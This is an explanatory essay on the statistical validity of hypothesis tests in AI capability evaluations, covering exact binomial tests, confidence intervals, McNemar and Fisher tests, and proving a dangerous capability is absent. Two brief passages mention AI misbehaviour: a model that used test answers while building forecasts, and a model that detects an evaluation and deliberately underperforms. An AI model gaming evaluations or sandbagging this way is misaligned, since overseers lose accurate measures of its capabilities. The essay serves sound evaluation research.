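# Statistical validity of hypothesis tests for AI capability evaluations

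## What does a hypothesis test of a capability claim show, and when is it valid?

An AI evaluation is an experiment in which an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its attempts. A *task* is one problem, such as an exam question or a software bug to fix. A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, often scored simply as pass or fail. Systems built on language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The *success rate* is the probability that a run succeeds, under a stated choice of tasks, prompts, tools and scoring. The evaluator can't observe this probability directly and has to infer it from the number of runs that pass.

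A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether scores support a claim while capping the probability of one particular mistake. Such tests are standard in most experimental sciences but still uncommon in AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published task sets with a scoring rule) and found that researchers rarely ran statistical tests. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cites that review as finding that 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

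### Turning a claim into a null hypothesis

A hypothesis test assesses whether the data justify rejecting a *null hypothesis*, which is usually the opposite of the claim. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*. If p is a system's success rate and p₀ is a threshold someone cares about, most capability claims take one of three forms.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Type I error |
|---|---|---|
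| The system exceeds the threshold | p ≤ p₀ | Crediting the system with an ability it lacks |
| The system falls below the threshold | p ≥ p₀ | Clearing a system that has the ability |
| System A beats system B | p for A ≤ p for B | Announcing an improvement that isn't there |

AI companies make claims of the first two kinds in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a score of 0.81 on a long virology task, against a benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability. The matching null hypothesis is that the model's expected score is 0.80 or less, and whether a gap of 0.01 is enough to reject it depends on how many runs there were and how much they varied. (Anthropic did not hang its decision on that hundredth. It conservatively treated the model as having the dangerous capability in question.)

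The February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains a claim in the other direction. Anthropic ran the model ten times on 45 hard software-repair tasks and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50%, or 22.5 tasks. The model solved 21.7 on average, so its observed score was below the threshold. Showing that its underlying success rate is below 50% would require rejecting the null hypothesis that the rate is 50% or more. As a rough approximation, we can treat the 450 runs as independent flips of one coin. The model succeeded 217 times, while a fair coin would average 225 heads and give 217 or fewer about 24% of the time. The scores therefore don't establish that the rate is below 50%, or that it is above 50%.

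The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines who carries the burden of proof. An evaluator who tests "p ≤ 50%" and fails to reject it has not shown that the system is incapable, because the evaluation may have had too few runs. With three runs, even three successes would not reject that hypothesis at the usual 5% level. For safety claims, the burden should probably fall on whoever wants to declare the system safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places it there by taking as its null hypothesis that a model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance, and certifying the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis. A type I error then means certifying an unreliable model, and a *type II error* means failing to certify a reliable one.

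The same logic applies to comparisons between systems, where the quantity of interest is the difference in scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of two fictional models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 mathematics questions. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.7 points. If the two scores varied independently, the difference of 2.5 points would have a standard error of about 1.0. Since both models answered the same questions, Miller subtracts the scores question by question. This lowers the standard error to 0.7, because an easy or hard set of questions tends to move both models' scores in the same direction. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular evaluations,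 so the method also reduces the standard error in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a system succeeds in 15 of 20 independent runs, and the claim is that its success rate exceeds 50%. The null hypothesis is p ≤ 0.5. At exactly p = 0.5, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of passes and fails are equally likely. The number of sequences with 15 or more passes is

15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700,

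and 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.021. This is the one-sided *p-value*: the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Where the null hypothesis allows several success rates, the p-value is the largest of these probabilities, which here comes from p = 0.5. It is one-sided because only high counts are evidence against p ≤ 0.5.

Before looking at the data, the evaluator picks a *level*, written α, as the upper limit on the probability of a type I error. With α = 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Fourteen successes would give a p-value of 0.058, so the evaluator needs at least 15 to reject.

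*Power* is the probability that the test rejects when a particular alternative is true. If the system's real success rate is 80%, it reaches 15 successes with probability 0.80. If the real rate is 70%, the probability is 0.42, so a system well above the threshold fails the test more often than it passes. A failure to reject after 20 runs is therefore weak evidence that the system's success rate is not above the threshold.

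A test's level limits how often it rejects true null hypotheses. The share of its rejections that are mistaken also depends on its power and on how many of the claims tested were true to begin with. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 systems at a level of 0.021, and 90 of them have a success rate of exactly 50% while 10 have a rate of 80%. On average, 90 × 0.021, or about 1.9, of the 50% systems will pass, along with 8 of the 80% systems. Roughly one pass in five is then false, even though the test worked as designed. A p-value of 0.021 therefore doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 2.1% chance of being true, though people often read it that way.

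### Validity as a worst case

The null hypothesis p ≤ 0.5 allows every success rate from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of a type I error differs between them. At p = 0.5 it is 0.021. At p = 0.4 it is 0.0016. A test is valid at level α if the largest of these probabilities stays within the limit:

max over every distribution P in the null hypothesis of P(the test rejects) ≤ α.

Strictly, it is a supremum, since a maximum may not exist. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) likewise defines a test as having level α if its type I error is at most α for *every* distribution in the null hypothesis. For independent runs with one common success rate, the worst case is at the boundary, p = 0.5, because lowering the success rate makes high success counts rarer. A null hypothesis that many distributions satisfy is called *composite*, and its worst case can be much harder to find than this one,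 as a later section explains.

A test is *finite-sample valid* if the inequality holds at every sample size, whether 5 runs or 5,000. A large-sample test guarantees only that the error probability settles at or below α as the sample grows, which sets no definite limit on the error probability at any particular sample size. According to *Asymptotic and compound e-values* (2024), most p-value constructions used in practice nevertheless rely on large-sample reasoning. Miller's recommendations do too, because they use the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal, bell-shaped curve.

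With 20 runs and p = 0.5, the share of successes has a standard error of √(0.25/20) = 0.112, and the normal approximation puts the 5% cutoff at 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.112 = 0.684. Fourteen successes out of 20 is 0.70, so the large-sample test rejects at 14 or more. The true probability of 14 or more successes is 0.058, so the test's false positive rate is 5.8% instead of the stated 5%. The excess is small here, but the large-sample argument doesn't guarantee that it will be small in other cases.

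A test described as finite-sample may have only a large-sample guarantee, so it helps to check how the test sets its cutoff. Feng and colleagues study evaluations in which a second language model judges the answers, and they use a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge errs. They describe their control of type I error as finite-sample, but their cutoff is a normal quantile multiplied by an estimated standard error, which gives a large-sample guarantee on the definition above. If the judge happens to catch every failure in a small human-labelled set, the estimated variance of its catch rate is zero, so the cutoff no longer accounts for uncertainty in that rate, even if the judge would have missed the next failure.

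### These tasks, or tasks like these?

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two success rates by the tasks they cover. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of tasks in the evaluation. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar tasks. When estimating benchmark accuracy, the only randomness is in the runs, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which tasks were sampled, since another sample could have been easier or harder.

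Miller's framework puts this into a formula. Let there be n tasks with K runs on each. Write V for the variance of the success rate from task to task, and W for the average variance between runs on the same task. The variance of the average score is

- W / (nK) for a claim about these tasks;
- (V + W/K) / n for a claim about the population, if the tasks are independent draws from it.

More runs per task shrink the first expression toward zero. They leave V/n untouched in the second. In an example of Miller's, where the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so even unlimited reruns remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Only more tasks remove the rest. (How to treat repeated runs properly is the subject of a later section.)

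The Claude Sonnet 4.6 result shows how much the p-value can depend on which claim is tested. Its average of 21.7 out of 45 is compatible with many patterns across tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the model always solves 19 of the tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the remaining 6 with probability 0.45, for an average of 21.7. Over ten trials, the run-to-run standard error is then about 0.39 tasks. The shortfall of 0.8 tasks from half is about two standard errors, for a one-sided p-value near 0.02. For the population claim, the standard error is about 3.2 tasks, so the same shortfall is a quarter of one standard error and the p-value is about 0.40. (Both p-values are large-sample approximations.) The same scores would therefore support "below half on these 45 tasks" but give almost no support to "below half on tasks like these". The earlier coin-flip calculation, which gave 24%,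 was not a good test of either claim.

NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. It also finds that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives confidence intervals that are too wide when estimating accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

Most readers of an evaluation want the population claim, which has the shakier premise. Miller calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and evaluators seldom have a list of all relevant tasks to draw from at random. *EvalSafetyGap* cites the finding from Bean and colleagues that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or choosing tasks that were easy to get. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, add that even a well-chosen question usually appears in a single hand-written phrasing, although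 models are sensitive to phrasing. A claim about how a system handles a question *however people put it* would also need a sample of phrasings. A test that is finite-sample valid for random draws from a population can still provide little information about tasks that were not drawn at random.

If each of the 20 runs used a new task drawn at random, the p-value of 0.021 for 15 successes applies to the population of tasks. If all 20 runs were attempts at one task, the p-value is the same, but it applies only to that task.

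### What a valid test leaves open

If the sampling was flawless and the test rejects the null hypothesis, the evaluator may conclude that the success rate exceeds the threshold. Whether the success rate measures the claimed capability is a separate question, which the literature calls *construct validity*. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose problems came from a popular programming-tutorial site. The scores are stable and the rankings barely change between repetitions, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. Adding more tasks from the same site would lower the p-value without fixing this problem.

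Similarly, in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluations, two trials of a forecasting task beat the threshold, but Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers while building its forecasts. No calculation on the scores alone would have revealed this, and the reviewers threw out both results.

Jo and Wilson go further and argue that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is. A plain average counts every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, instead infers a hidden ability from which questions a system got right, so two systems with the same average can receive different ability estimates. The evaluator has to choose one of these quantities before running a hypothesis test, and the test can't show which is the better choice. *Validating Claims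 About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, reduces the problem to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. A significance test helps with the third question only after someone has answered the first two.

A test's result also depends on whether the system was trying its best and had what it needed to succeed. Evaluators use the term *capability elicitation* for finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a system can do. Elicitation matters most for claims that a system falls below a threshold, because a failure may reflect only poor prompting, while a success still counts however the system was prompted. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals were lowering scores on some of its biology evaluations, and took several of the reported scores from an earlier version without the safeguards that make the model refuse. A test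 on the refusing version could have validly rejected "p ≥ p₀", but p would have been a success rate that isn't relevant to concerns about misuse.

Elicitation also uses up data. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different tasks from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with a smaller tuning share when tasks are plentiful. An evaluator with 100 tasks who follows this split has 20 to 30 left for the test.

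## Which tests keep their error rate when tasks are few or successes are rare?

An evaluator with 20 or 30 tasks left after tuning needs a test that keeps its error rate at that size. The usual choice is the normal approximation, which has much larger errors when the threshold is near 0% or 100%, because the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in a fixed number of independent runs) is lopsided there. In the earlier 20-run example, the false positive rate was only slightly off (5.8% instead of 5%) because the threshold was 50%, where the distribution is symmetric.

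### Why the normal approximation fails near 0% and 100%

Most error bars on evaluation scores show a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The percentage the method actually achieves is its *coverage*. A 95% interval consists of the values that the matching two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject, so if the interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time, the test has too many false positives.

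With k successes in n runs, the standard large-sample interval (the *Wald interval*) is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n.

The square root is the estimated standard error. If a system fails all 20 of its runs, p̂ is 0, so the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The estimated standard error is also 0 if the system succeeds on all 20, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%.

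When successes are rare, the interval often shrinks to a single point. If the true success rate is 5%, the system fails all 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and the interval then contains only 0, which misses the true rate. Including the other possible misses, coverage is 64% instead of 95%. The matching test can do even worse. After 20 failures, it rejects the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 1% at any significance level, although a system with a rate of exactly 1% fails all 20 runs 82% of the time.

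A standard bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. If those scores are all failures, every new sample is too, so the estimated uncertainty is zero even though the model might succeed on other attempts.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to measure how often each type of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of independent pass/fail scores at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the whole experiment five times. At 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and also in a separate simulation with related groups of questions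 (covered in a later section).

The figure of 92.5% is an average over all success rates, most of them far from 0% and 100%. At 100 questions and a true rate of 1%, the calculated coverage is 63%, because the system gets nothing right 37% of the time. No single sample size therefore makes the Wald interval safe. Textbooks often offer rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected successes and five expected failures, but *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the common rules "misleading and defective in several respects".

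### Three replacements

The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but changes the standard error. To decide whether a threshold p₀ belongs in the interval, it uses √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), the standard error if p₀ were the true rate. This standard error isn't zero when the system fails every run, so the interval still has a sensible width.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve approximation. It contains every threshold that neither of two one-sided exact tests, each at 2.5%, would reject. Since those tests are finite-sample valid, the interval's coverage is at least 95% for every success rate and every number of independent runs. It is somewhat conservative because success counts are whole numbers, so an exact test's false positive rate usually can't equal its nominal level. For example, the earlier test that required 15 successes out of 20 had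 a nominal level of 5% but a real false positive rate of 2.1%.

A *Bayesian credible interval* starts from a prior distribution over success rates and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, k successes in n runs give a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Bowyer and colleagues found that this interval and Wilson's had close to nominal coverage, even in small samples. They recommend either over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide.

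Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew success rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. When success rates follow the prior, a 95% credible interval must contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time on average. The Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the Wald interval when they tried other distributions. Coverage averaged over many success rates is also a different guarantee from a test's level, which must hold at the worst rate in the null hypothesis.

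*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations based on simulations. For pass/fail scores, Arawjo simulated 12 success rates from 2% to 98% at sample sizes up to 100, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination. The last two columns below come from those simulations, and the middle two apply each formula to 20 runs.

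| 95% interval | 15 successes in 20 | 0 successes in 20 | Average coverage (Arawjo) | Lowest coverage (Arawjo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 56% to 94% | 0% to 0% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 53% to 89% | 0% to 16.1% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 53% to 89% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 94.9% | 81.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 51% to 91% | 0% to 16.8% | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The average coverage of Wald intervals is much lower in Arawjo's simulation than in the one by Bowyer and colleagues, mainly because Arawjo included more small samples and more success rates near 0% or 100%. At 15 questions, it was 69.1%. Bootstrap intervals did about as badly, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 questions. The problem also occurs with real data. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, Wald coverage at 15 questions was 84.9%.

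The Bayesian interval's coverage is almost perfect on average but falls as low as 81%. Ten questions at a true success rate of 2% would produce coverage about this low. The system would fail every question 82% of the time, and the rest of the time the interval would miss the true rate, because even one success puts its lower end above 2%.

The Wilson interval looks safer in the table, but the simulations included no success rates below 2%. With 20 runs and a true rate just under 0.9%, a single success puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate, and coverage falls to 84%. Used as a one-sided test at a nominal 2.5% level, the interval would reject the hypothesis that the rate is 0.88% or less after one success in 20 runs, but the actual false positive rate is 16%. Evaluators who want to show that a system *sometimes* manages a rare and dangerous task are working with success rates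 this low.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores. Brown and colleagues also recommend it for small samples, along with a Bayesian interval that uses a slightly different prior. That advice seems right for error bars on a chart, where a small shortfall in coverage at some success rates does little harm. When a decision depends on whether a system is above or below a threshold, the exact test is better because it is the only one of the four with a guaranteed limit on its error rate. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's, which is a fairly small loss of precision.

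### Comparing two systems on a few tasks

There are also exact tests of whether system A beats system B. If both systems attempt the same tasks once each, the exact *McNemar test* uses only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds, because tasks where both get the same result don't show which is better. If the tasks are independent draws from a population and A is no better than B, the probability that A is the one that succeeded on any such task is at most one half.

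Suppose the systems disagree on 10 of 50 tasks and A wins 8 of the 10. The one-sided p-value is the probability of 8 or more heads in 10 fair coin flips, (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.055, which is just above the 5% level. The *mid-p* test, a popular variant, counts only half the probability of the observed result. This lowers the p-value to 0.033, so the evaluator would report an improvement.

The mid-p version is less conservative than the exact test, but it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. Averaged over Arawjo's simulated comparisons, the exact test had a false positive rate of 1.0% and detected real differences 28% of the time, against 1.9% and 33% for mid-p. The worst-case false positive rates were 5.3% for the exact test and 7.7% for mid-p. With only 300 repetitions per case, 5.3% is well within simulation noise of 5%, and some of the excess for mid-p may be noise too.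 Arawjo recommends mid-p, but for an evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit on false claims of progress, five percentage points of extra power probably don't justify losing that guarantee.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Safety decisions often depend on showing that a system can't do something. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term *inability argument* for a case that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. It says confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

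No finite number of runs can show that a success rate is exactly zero, so evaluators can only claim that it is below some threshold p₀. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) frames this as a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the capability is present at a rate of p₀ or more.

The simplest case is a system that fails every run. If its success rate is p, it fails n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p grows, so within the null hypothesis it is largest at p = p₀. Zero successes therefore reject the null hypothesis at level α when

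(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α.

Solving for p₀ gives the smallest threshold that n failures can rule out:

p₀ = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 20 and α = 0.05 this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. Twenty failures in 20 runs are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 13.9%, or about one success in seven attempts. (The table gave 16.8% because a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% of the error on each side.) Solving for n instead gives the number of failures needed to rule out a chosen rate:

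n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

A threshold of 1% requires 299 runs, and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold requires about ten times as many runs.

Other fields reached the same formula long ago. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean no risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember a simpler version, the "rule of three": if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, for n above 30. The rule works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also gives 2,995, as the number of human-written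 documents that a detector of AI text must process without a false alarm to show a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It warns that the bound isn't a probability that the true rate is low, that the evaluator has to fix n in advance, and that documents with a common author or prompt may not count as independent.

The large-sample methods also do badly here. A one-sided Wilson test at the 5% level rules out a 12% success rate after 20 straight failures, but a system with that rate fails 20 times in a row 7.8% of the time. More runs don't fully fix this, because evaluators use larger samples to rule out smaller rates. For the smallest rate that the Wilson test would rule out after n failures, the false positive rate approaches 6.7% as n grows and always stays above 5%.

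### Allowing for a few successes

Requiring zero successes keeps the sample small, but the test then often fails to clear systems that are well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the system's true success rate is 0.2%. The system has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 runs without a success, so the evaluator would fail to clear it nearly half the time.

The remedy is to plan for more runs and tolerate a success or two. These are exact binomial calculations for ruling out a rate of 1% at the 5% level:

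| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 97% |

The evaluator has to pick a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one success and then extends to 473 is using a different test, with a false positive rate of 7.6%. (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a valid sequential version that saves up to 40% of the runs on average when the capability is absent. A later section covers such methods.)

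*KinyaMed* (2026) calculates how many items a medical evaluation needs to show that a system labels fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine. Assuming a true rate of 0.2%, an error allowance of 2.5% on each side and power of at least 80%, the evaluation needs 720 items, and the system can make at most two errors and still pass. The calculation also requires the power to stay above 80% at the next nine sample sizes, because adding one item can lower the power when cutoffs are whole numbers. The 720 figure is a minimum because it assumes independent items, and the real ones came from a small set of seed phrases.

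Using a different test statistic wouldn't reduce these numbers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of independent pass/fail runs, the test that rejects for low success counts is the most powerful one at its level for every true rate below the threshold. To hit that level exactly, the test rejects with a set probability when the count equals the cutoff. The proof uses the fact that, once we know the count, the order of successes and failures carries no information about the rate. A stronger claim from the same number of runs therefore requires more informative runs.

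Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their exact tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, with too few runs to rule out the success rates that mattered for the accompanying policy claims. Those rates had to be inferred from the claims, so another reader might choose different thresholds and judge some of the evaluations differently. Developers could remove this source of disagreement by stating the threshold, p₀, when they claim that a capability is absent.

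Testing several capabilities raises the required number of failures again. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. An evaluator who reports separately on ten capabilities, and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring *any* of them absent, would need 528 failures on each to rule out a 1% success rate. The correction isn't necessary if the evaluator's only claim is that all ten are absent, and they make it only when all ten tests reject. That claim is false only if at least one capability is present, and the test for that capability already limits the error to 5%.

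### How much does a clean result say about rare harms?

The zero-success bound shows which success rates a clean result rules out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change someone's beliefs. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a company. The argument uses only elementary algebra, so readers can check it.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers, one with twice the rate of the other. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of no harmful answers to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench is 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594 at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771 at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally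 likely would still give the higher rate a probability of 44% after seeing no harmful answers. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and that probability falls to about 7%.

The same benchmark is therefore fairly informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare ones. The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined had 2,100 items. Even on a suite that size, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 12% chance of producing no harmful outputs, and at a rate of 0.01% the chance is 81%. A run on AdvBench with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and Kaur suggests that developers report this bound instead of just saying that they saw no harmful outputs. Readers often can't calculate the bound themselves. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

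These figures are correct, but two of Kaur's other statements need qualification. According to the abstract, above a certain harm rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For 520 prompts, this crossover is at about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, however, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, as Kaur notes in the body of the paper. We would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one is reassuring. The headline examples, at 0.5% and 1%, therefore compare a very reassuring result with a mildly reassuring one. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

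Kaur also writes that when the question is whether a model can produce some output at all, zero successes barely change the odds, however many trials there are. This holds only while the number of trials times a capable model's success rate is small. If a capable model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 520 failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.95 for capable versus incapable, which is close to no evidence. After 30,000 failures the ratio is 0.05, but the cost of that many runs is an obstacle.

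Kaur's more constructive suggestion is to raise the chance that each trial exposes the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign by skilled attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is stronger evidence than 4,000 prompts in the 0.1% example. This strength depends on the attackers succeeding much less often against the acceptable model. If they succeeded against it 85% of the time, the ratio would be 0.67, and a failed campaign would be weak evidence.

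A campaign of 100 prompts in which each builds on the last counts as only one trial. The evaluator also has to know how often the procedure succeeds against a capable model. Kaur proposes measuring this on a reference model known to have the capability, but that estimate will be too high if the model under test detects the evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

### A non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference

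The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology shows how hard it is to establish that an effect is absent when the outcome is rare. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

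Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues used *Fisher's exact test*, which takes the total of nine successes as given and calculates how likely each split between the groups would be if the models made no difference. The probability of at least four successes in the language-model group is 0.759, so this outcome shows no sign of a benefit.

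With only nine successes in total, the test had little chance of finding a significant difference, because at least eight of them would have had to be in the language-model group for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, and they describe it as underpowered.

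To claim that the models give no important help, an evaluator would need to start from the null hypothesis that they do, as with p ≥ p₀ above. Oxford's physiology department (DPAG) promotes this approach as *equivalence testing*. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. This usually takes two one-sided tests, one in each direction, but a safety evaluator mainly needs the one for ruling out a large increase.

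In the trial, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If a doubling is the smallest effect that matters, the null hypothesis is that the ratio is 2 or more. The trial does not reject this hypothesis, because the interval contains 2. The interval excludes a tripling, but its limits are rough because it was calculated with a large-sample method from only nine successes. The conclusion that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore defensible only if "substantially" means by a factor of about 2.6 or more.

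Other results from the same trial point towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A Bayesian model that pooled all five laboratory tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, someone who read only the main p-value of 0.759 could easily conclude that the models did not help.

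By a rough large-sample calculation, ruling out a doubling with 80% power at the 5% level would have taken about 360 participants per group, nearly five times as many as took part. This assumes a true success rate of 6.6% in both groups.

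## What happens when the null hypothesis covers many possible situations?

The hypothesis that language models double novices' success rate can be true for many different success rates without the models. Similarly, "both systems are equally accurate" is true whether both solve 10% of tasks or both solve 90%. The baseline success rate and the shared accuracy are examples of what statisticians call a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that affects how often a test rejects even though the hypothesis isn't about it. The false positive rate therefore has to stay at or below α for every value the parameter could take.

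When two systems attempt the same tasks, the most important nuisance parameter is how often one passes and the other fails. Suppose two equally accurate systems attempt 50 tasks drawn at random. If they disagree on half of all tasks in the population, system A finishes six or more tasks ahead 13.6% of the time. If they disagree on only 4%, this happens about 0.02% of the time. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy allows both disagreement rates, so a six-task lead could be ordinary luck or strong evidence of a difference, depending on the rate.

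Evaluators have three standard remedies. They can calculate the p-value for every possible value of the nuisance parameter and report the largest. Sometimes they can *condition* on part of the data, so that the p-value no longer depends on the nuisance parameter. Otherwise they can use an inequality that holds for every distribution in the null hypothesis, though this usually reduces the test's power.

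### Conditioning the unknown away

The exact McNemar test is an example of conditioning, because it uses only the tasks on which the two systems disagree, meaning one passes and the other fails. Let d be the probability that they disagree on a task. If the systems are equally accurate, "only A passes" and "only B passes" each have probability d/2. Given a disagreement, the probability that A is the one that passes is (d/2)/d = 1/2, which doesn't depend on d. The number of tasks that only A passes, among M disagreements, therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in M fair coin flips, however accurate the systems are and however often they disagree.

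Suppose 16 tasks separate the systems and 12 of them favour A. The one-sided p-value is the probability of 12 or more heads in 16 flips:

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 2,517 / 65,536 = 0.038.

The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.077. An evaluator who planned to test only whether A is better would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, while one who would have reported a difference in either direction would not. Picking the direction after seeing the scores doubles the false positive rate.

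The number of disagreements, M, is random, but the test's overall false positive rate still cannot exceed α, because it is an average of the rates at each possible M, none of which exceeds α. Fisher's exact test, from the biology trial, is conditional in the same way.

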